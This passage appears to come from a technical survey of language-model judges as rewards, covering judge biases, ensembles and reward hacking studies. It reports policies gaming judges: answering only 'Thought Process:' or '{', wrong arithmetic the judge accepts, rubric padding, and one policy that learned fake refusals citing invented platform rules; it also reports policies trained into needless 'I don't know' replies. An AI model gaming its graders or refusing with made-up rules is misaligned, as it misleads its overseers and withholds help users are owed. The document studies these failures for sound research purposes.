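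Raw agreement overstates a judge's skill, because even random verdicts sometimes match the label. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, so guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 84.9% agreement on MT-Bench but a κ of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77. The reported percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, so the low κ probably also reflects disagreement about what counts as a tie.

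### Random error and systematic error

Suppose a judge gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and it accepts D, the polished wrong answer, 70% of the time. A single vote on D then has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. The average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of 0.46/√8, or about 0.16. This scatter is the *random error*, and more votes reduce it. The *systematic error* is the difference between the expected score of 0.7 and the 0 that D deserves, and more votes from the same judge don't change it.

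More votes can even make the result worse. Suppose the judge accepts C, the right answer in unusual wording, only 60% of the time. With one vote each, D beats C 28% of the time, C beats D 18% of the time, and the rest are ties. With 100 votes each, D beats C more than 90% of the time. Using a majority verdict instead of an average doesn't help either, because a majority of nine votes would accept D about 90% of the time.

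Training averages over thousands of updates, so random error in the scores mostly makes learning slower and less steady, but systematic error changes what the policy learns.

A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated their tests with the same prompts, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 21 judges, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the largest position bias, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have chosen one of the worst judges in the study.

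A judge that wavers on close calls will also change some verdicts after any edit to the prompt, relevant or not, and these changes can be wrongly attributed to the edit. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by sending each original prompt twice. If a judge repeats 91% of its verdicts on an identical prompt and keeps 85% after the edit, the edit accounts for 6 changed verdicts in 100, a difference they call the *excess*. Their five judges from 2026, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, repeated 91–98% of their verdicts on everyday requests and 97% or more on questions with a definite answer.

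### The order of the answers

Position bias is the best-known bias of prompted judges, and it has shrunk the most. In older studies that Norman and colleagues cite, swapping the order of two answers changed 25–50% of verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues measured an excess of 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for the five from 2026.

Position bias persists in some judges. The same researchers found it in all eight *typed decision models* they tested. These models are a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. The excess from this bias was as high as 24, although every prompt told the models to ignore the order.

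Order is also the easiest bias to remove, because the developer controls it. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the two probabilities cancels the bias exactly, but takes twice as many judge calls. A judge that grades one answer at a time avoids order bias altogether. Length and tone biases are harder to remove because length and tone are part of the answer itself, so a developer can't simply swap them.

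### Length, tone and citations

Early studies found that judges favoured longer answers. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for each of their judges. But a correlation near zero can also occur when opposite errors on different answers cancel out, and it gives little evidence about how judges treat padding.

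Lukassen and colleagues tested padding by taking pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer, and padding the clearer one. All five judges from 2026 penalised the padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the older group, rewarded it. Fein and colleagues found the same overcorrection in recent reward models. Some of the judges' penalty may be sound judgement, since padding makes an answer less clear and the paired answers differed only in clarity.

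Emotional tone strongly affected judges' verdicts, and the effect hasn't weakened since 2024. In these tests, a language model rewrote one of the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Averaged over the padding and tone tests, the five newer judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Invented citations attached to the better answer also changed verdicts. Neither result measures bias alone. Some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which suggests that some of them damaged more than the tone. A judge may also be right to distrust a citation that doesn't exist. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested a broader set of 12 biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from 2025, was still highly susceptible to several of them.

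Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised the median typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. A benchmark that adds citations only to worse answers would therefore show this bias as an improvement.

Counting only changed verdicts also understates the effect on a reward. On about a fifth of the prompts in the tests of tone, citations, order and claimed popularity, the median typed decision model's verdict stayed the same but its probability moved by more than 0.10. If a developer uses that probability as the reward, the reward shifts by the same amount.

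### A judge's own writing

Judges may favour their own answers (*self-preference*) or answers from related models (*family preference*). Counting how often a judge picks these answers can't establish either bias, because the answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes using tasks with checkable answers or adjusting statistically for quality to get around this problem. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) adjusts for quality with a regression and identifies a further bias, for or against models that generate text in the same way as the judge.

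Yang and colleagues instead compared answers of equal quality. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that excluded the judge's own answers. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and were sometimes more biased. Relying on language models to decide which answers were equal weakens this method. Three human experts agreed with that sorting on 79.8% of the pairs in a deliberately difficult sample.

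Other studies found weaker self-preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a judge preferred its own model family with how often other judges preferred that family. The difference was +3.8% for a Gemma model, +2.6% for a Llama model and −2.8% for a Qwen model, which means the Qwen judge preferred its own family less often than other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong family preference among the three frontier models it used as judges. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which used tasks that combine images and text, found some self-preference in every model it tested. The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and the models, so a developer can't assume it is negligible.

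A judge can favour its own output without recognising it as its own, because the same preferences shape its answers and its verdicts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. They asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style and got a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one. They didn't ask the model to judge the charts, but a model that mistook clutter for thoroughness would make cluttered charts and also grade cluttered charts highly, whoever made them.

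Shared tastes are a bigger concern for training than self-recognition. If a judge adds the same bonus to everything a related policy writes, GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's mean reward, so training is unaffected. But if the judge and the policy share a particular mistake or taste, only some answers in the group get the bonus, and the policy learns to write more answers like those.

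### The wording of the instructions

Telling a judge to ignore something doesn't reliably work. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge they tested to disregard length, but the newer ones still penalised padding.

Changes that carry no information can also affect verdicts. The researchers put the same text into three layouts for the typed decision models, and the layout alone changed about 5% of verdicts, ranging from about 1% for the most stable model to about 10% for the least. For a stronger test, they added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, and they also tried smaller majorities. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Two typed decision models built from it changed 26 and 27, so a judge doesn't necessarily inherit the robustness of the model it came from.

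### What rubrics, references and reasoning improve

**Rubrics** break one overall verdict into several narrower ones. Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt, having judges compare answers one dimension at a time. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, leaving about two thirds of it. They also cite Hashemi and colleagues, whose calibrated rubric with several dimensions halved the error in predicting human ratings. But *Who Judges Matters* cites a study that found that judges also favor their own model family when grading with rubrics.

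Asking about each criterion separately doesn't always reduce bias, either. When Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about six criteria separately and averaged the results, the average bias rose in six of the eight models, stayed the same in one and fell in one. A tone or citation that sways a model's verdict on accuracy can presumably sway its verdict on helpfulness too, in which case averaging the two doesn't remove the error.

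**Reference answers** address judges' weakness at checking correctness, because the judge only has to compare two results instead of solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues were already using them this way in 2023. A judge that compares only final results can still accept a lucky guess, just as a rule-based checker can. A reference also doesn't make the judge neutral in other respects. The study of image-and-text judges found that adding one changed the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-preference in most cases, but didn't establish that it removes the bias. Many tasks, such as explaining something to a beginner, have no single reference answer.

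**Longer reasoning** should help most where the judge has to work something out. Lukassen and colleagues cite a comparison in which Jev, a typed decision model that writes no reasoning, came within three points of GPT-6 where the verdict could be read directly from the text, but fell behind on mathematics and code. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4, so the JudgeBench scores in the table may understate what those models can do. Reasoning may also reduce position bias, since Qwen3.8-27B writes an explanation and has little of this bias, while the typed decision models built on it write none and have more. But those models were also trained differently and receive the question in a different form, so the missing explanation may not be the cause. Reasoning helps less with tone, since all five of the 2026 judges wrote an explanation before each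 verdict and emotional rewrites still changed which answer they preferred.

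## What happens when a model is trained against a prompted judge?

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of reward hacking in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 questions with known answers. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each of the smaller model's answers with the reference answer and replied YES or NO, and each YES earned a reward of 1.

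During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small KL penalty. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, its entire answer was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases, and most of the rest were phrases like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct. Its task should have been easy, since it had the reference answer and only needed to compare.

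### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contain no answer, including a blank space, a full stop, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses across five sets of questions, and how accurate the same judges were on a benchmark of ordinary answers. The worst case is the combination of response and question set with the highest false positive rate.

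| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted (average) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, fine-tuned to grade) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
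| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicts this weakness poorly. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses more than four times as often. Larger judges are not necessarily less vulnerable either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty responses than those with 32 and 72 billion.

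The researchers suspect that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and compare the reference with its own solution, ignoring the response it should be grading. In support of this, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on school mathematics fell from 88% to 0% when the question was removed from the prompt. On a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs the question there to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

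Giving the judge more computation was a less reliable remedy. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, the average false positive rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers fixed this by training a judge on examples of such responses. They had a language model write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it. They labelled these sentences NO, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. The resulting model, Master-RM-7B, rejected almost all of the ten empty responses, although none of them were in its training data. It also matched GPT-4o in its agreement with human graders.

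However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded answers. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, had an average false positive rate of 1.1%. Adding the fragments mattered more for the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judge, so their study does not show what a policy would have found next. New empty responses are easy to find. An automated search for similar phrases produced "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on half of the school mathematics problems.

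### How a policy finds a flaw

A judge that accepts a lone colon does no damage if the policy never answers with one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With N answers per training step, a pattern's *exposure* is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern and FPR is the judge's false positive rate on it. Suppose each step has 256 answers, 2% of them consist only of "Thought process:", and the judge accepts that response 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about three rewarded exploits per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces once in 1,000 answers has an exposure of only 0.23. At that rate, it would take the policy about 13 times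 as long to collect the same number of rewards.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems to test whether policies first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. In each run, one of seven judges supplied the only reward. The researchers tracked 14 known patterns, including a lone "{", fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct.

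The starting model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Even with a judge that accepted them all, that would give less than one rewarded exploit every 30 steps. Three control runs with a policy that hadn't learned the patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, after replacing some with answers that used the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the starting model, so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily judges accepted it.

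The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 seeded runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, which is false positive rate multiplied by frequency. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

In these runs, the patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Six further runs used two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs.

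All 12 seeded runs with exploitation used hard prompts, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight tries. None of the 12 runs on easy prompts led to exploitation, even though some patterns had high exposure there. GRPO's advantage helps to explain the difference. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

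Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about 20% of answers to hard prompts, which gives an advantage of about 1.9, and about 64% of answers to easy prompts, which gives 0.7. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time does much better than the average answer to a hard prompt but slightly worse than the average answer to an easy one, so training on easy prompts would discourage it. The two sets of prompts came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

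Training a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematics. On the hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original.

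Newer judges still differ widely. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else on the list. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

Blocking one pattern may only delay exploitation. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern exploited first, the policy exploited a different one, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict the whole course of training. Once one exploit makes up most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the group's average. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then become more common, and in several runs such a pattern became dominant.

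The main gap in this evidence is that the researchers chose the patterns in advance and had to teach them to a small model. A larger model might find patterns that no one has anticipated.

### Wrong answers that look right

An exploit can look like an ordinary response, particularly when the judge has no reference answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example from school mathematics in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy works out all three numbers correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge accepts the answer, and a filter for empty responses would not catch it.

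Training can make wrong answers that the judge accepts much more common. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics using their own verdicts on their answers as the reward, in a setting that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the models accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so accepting them was not just a quirk of one model.

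Wang asked what determines how fast and how far this goes. One theory is that it depends on the gap between judge and policy, so a judge far more capable than the policy should stay reliable for longer. The alternative is that the judge's own ability matters most, whichever policy it grades. To distinguish between these theories, Wang tested 12 pairings of policies, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and a range of judges.

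The table shows the seven judges that graded the smaller policy. *AUC* is the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. At the start, the policy solved 33% of the test problems.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
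| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Better judges tended to be hacked less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between a judge's AUC and the level at which hacking settled across all 12 pairings. Within each family, the larger judge did better, but size was a poor predictor across families. The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters ended up accepting about half of wrong answers, while the OLMo judge of the same size accepted almost nine in ten.

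The evidence on speed is weaker. The 0.5-billion policy and its 3-billion judge had a larger capability gap than the 1.5-billion policy and its 7-billion judge, so the gap theory predicts that the 3-billion judge would last at least as long. Instead, its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the theory, but it is one of only two comparisons planned for this purpose, and the data from all 12 pairings don't statistically distinguish the two explanations.

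They also leave open what happens when the judge is clearly weaker than the policy, because the only judge smaller than its policy solved about as many problems as the policy did. Kenton and colleagues, whose work on debate Wang cites, report that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy.

No pairing of policy and judge raised average accuracy on the test problems by more than four percentage points. To check whether the judges were at fault, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve under them. Its fall to 2% or 9% accuracy under the weakest judges is clear evidence against those judges, because its accuracy didn't fall when correctness was the reward.

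A developer who watched only the training answers could have missed all of this, because their accuracy rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four cases that the study examined more closely, the rise came mostly from the policy's random samples becoming more like the answers it was already most likely to give. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy gained 23 points in accuracy on random samples but only 3.5 when it always chose the most likely next token, and chance could explain the smaller gain.

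### Reasoning judges as rewards

If some of these mistakes come from careless reading, a judge that reasons before it grades might avoid them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests, where no program can check the answers. The researchers treated scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true reward. They fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce those scores, which ran from 0 to 9, then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, as they had learned to do from gpt-oss-120b.

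Policies overoptimised against every judge that gave its score immediately. Most reached the maximum score from the judge they were trained against, while gpt-oss-120b's score for their answers fell. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented this, though larger judges delayed it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policy still exploited the judge.

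The reasoning judges only seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against them also got increasingly high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and the rise became much steeper after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B produced a refusal claiming that platform rules prohibited writing text. The answer then added a line marking the end of the response, praise for the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. All 100 answers that the researchers inspected used this strategy.

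The trick still worked even when the instructions for gpt-oss-120b targeted it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts by adding fake requirements to the user's request and then meeting them.

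The benefit of reasoning depended on how the judge had learned to reason. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, the policies again fooled only the judge they were trained against. The smaller of these judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as before (85.1 against 85.9), so a test on fixed answers would hardly have revealed the difference. One explanation is that judges that copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool them could fool gpt-oss-120b too.

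This is a problem for research as well as training. Many experiments on reward hacking use a strong language model to represent the true reward, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold reward model. Here, anyone who relied on that measurement without reading the answers would have concluded that training had succeeded. The effect was weaker for policies based on two Qwen models, though, which did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

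### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

A rubric's specific criteria should leave less room for a judge to be fooled. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this at the company Scale AI on medical and scientific questions. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share that it met:

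$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers.

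At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. They counted a credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of incorrect new credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

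The judges mostly failed in three ways, which were about equally common. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug but not its dose. They credited a claim that the answer only implied. They also accepted something on the same topic as the criterion but different from what it required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A panel of similar judges might therefore repeat many of the same errors.

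The stronger judge also couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's when they judged overall quality without them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained policy had improved mainly in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined.

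The reward formula may explain this. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, and most of the gains came from criteria that checked whether something was present. An answer that meets eight of ten equally weighted criteria gets a reward of 0.8. Adding three false statements leaves the reward unchanged, or raises it to 0.9 if one of them satisfies a ninth criterion. A policy can therefore gain by making more claims, even if some are wrong and the judge applies the criteria perfectly.

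The researchers' evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges without rubrics have their own biases. Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges penalise padding, so the judges may have favoured the original model partly because its answers were shorter. That wouldn't explain the decline in factual correctness, unless the judges also rated answers as less accurate because they were longer.

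Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign than calling a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap closely tracked the panel's scores. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while the training reward kept rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) runs controlled tests by planting known biases in a rubric judge and recording when the policy starts to exploit them.

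### Right answers that the judge rejects

The judges discussed so far did damage by accepting too much. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that a judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers, if the rejections fall on one kind of question. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

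With an ordinary threshold, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies learned to answer everything. To teach the policies to abstain, the researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers and could reject an answer it rated 96% likely to be right.

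One policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on 750 questions, 17 of which asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic. The untrained model answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those correct answers. Before training, the model also knew the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training data. After 120 training steps, it replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about them. It still answered almost every question about the capitals of present-day states.

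Refusing was the better strategy under this reward. If the judge accepts one right answer in 12, a correct answer earns 0.08 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. The policy had also retained most of the capitals. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

To confirm that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed table of verdicts copied from another strict judge. They then changed only the entries for the 12 answers.

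| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals refused by the Llama policy | Former-state capitals refused by the Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The first row shows that strictness alone makes a policy give up some capitals. The rest of the loss depends on which answers the table rejects. With a more lenient table, which accepted as many answers as a real answer key would, rejecting all 12 instead of none raised the Llama policy's refusals from 5% to 90%.

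When the judge rejected only some answers of a given kind, the policy learned to withhold most of them. Across four strict judges, the Llama policy refused to name 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The overall figures hid this loss because the judges changed which questions the policies refused without increasing the total. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often.

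When a judge here rewarded a particular wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' "Thought Process:" spread to almost all questions because its form works whatever the question is. A policy can generalise from the form of an answer or the kind of question, but it learns little about other events from a wrong date for one.

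Training caused no loss of former-state capitals when the judge had better information, whether the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5 without a reference answer or Qwen, at its ordinary threshold, with the reference answer.

Yue and Vance also trained policies without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward. These policies did about as well as those trained with the answer key, and refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. In one of the six combinations of model and dataset, it fell 3.4 points short of training with the answer key until the researchers required more samples to agree.

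These results come from short factual questions and fairly small models. In one attempt on a different task, where models decided which requests to refuse, the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category. It is therefore unknown how often such losses occur outside factual questions.

Combining judges did not protect a category that one of them doubted. A jury of five models from different developers accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The jury was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But at the same strictness, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the policies then refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known.

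The vote failed because the judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one of the four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A jury could still have an advantage at a looser setting. When the jury accepted as many wrong answers as a moderately strict single judge, it rejected two to four of the 12 right answers, while the single judges rejected four to eight. The researchers did not train a policy with that looser jury.

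## Does averaging several reward models or judges help?

Averaging cancels mistakes that the members of an ensemble make on different answers, but not a *shared error*, which all of them make on the same answer. Shared errors are why the five-judge jury still rejected correct answers about former states. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on both its size and how similar its members' errors are.

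### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose J judges are equally good. Each judge's score for an answer is the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The error in the judges' average score then has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second term grows towards ρ. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five judges leaves 60% of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 50%.

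Training and best-of-n favour the answers with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high because of errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this can matter. If the errors are normally distributed and someone keeps the best-scoring of K candidates, the average score overrates that candidate by an expected amount of at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

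The bound leaves out any bonus that the judges give to every answer to a prompt, since this doesn't affect which answer wins. For σ = 1 and K = 1,000, it gives these values:

| Number of judges | Correlation of errors (ρ) | Error variance of the average (v) | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

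Going from one judge to five cuts the bound by more than half if the judges' errors are independent, but by less than a quarter if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more judges would lower the bound by at most another 0.3. Five judges with a correlation of 0.2 would give a smaller bound (2.2) than an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.5.

These figures are upper bounds. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which used up to 32 candidates, the actual overrating never exceeded 56% of the bound. But the bound also assumes that errors stay the same size however far the search goes. A policy in training moves towards unfamiliar answers, where the judges' errors may grow, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

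Correlated errors also limit how much accuracy improves as models are added. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives a formula for pooling several models' scores on a yes-or-no question. If each model alone were right 84% of the time, nine models with independent errors would together be right 99.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, nine models would be right only 91% of the time, and an unlimited number 92%.

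*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof, which applies to training itself. It considers n reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs, and the best possible policy under a KL penalty when the reward is their average. If the reward models are right on average about every answer, the upper limit on this policy's shortfall, compared with a policy trained on the true reward, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it. If the reward models share a bias, the policy converges to the policy that is best under the biased reward, and adding more reward models doesn't help.

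The proof is little help in deciding how many reward models to use. For rewards between −1 and 1, its worst-case limit on the shortfall contains a factor of e^(2/β)/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. That factor is about 7 when β is 1, but almost 5 billion when β is 0.1. The real shortfall may be far smaller, but the researchers ran no experiments with ensembles to measure it.

### Why agreement between judges proves little

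If ensemble members disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong, but they can also all agree and be wrong. Suppose five judges all give a score of 2 to D, the polished wrong answer to the train question, when it deserves −1. The scores alone would not reveal the error, because they would be the same if D deserved a 2.

Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem is general. For any set of scores, if we raise the assumed true quality of some answers and lower every judge's assumed error on those answers by the same amount, the scores don't change. No calculation based on the scores alone can therefore distinguish the two situations.

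Disagreement can even point the wrong way. If the judges have no separate biases towards particular prompts, the expected variance of their scores around the average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

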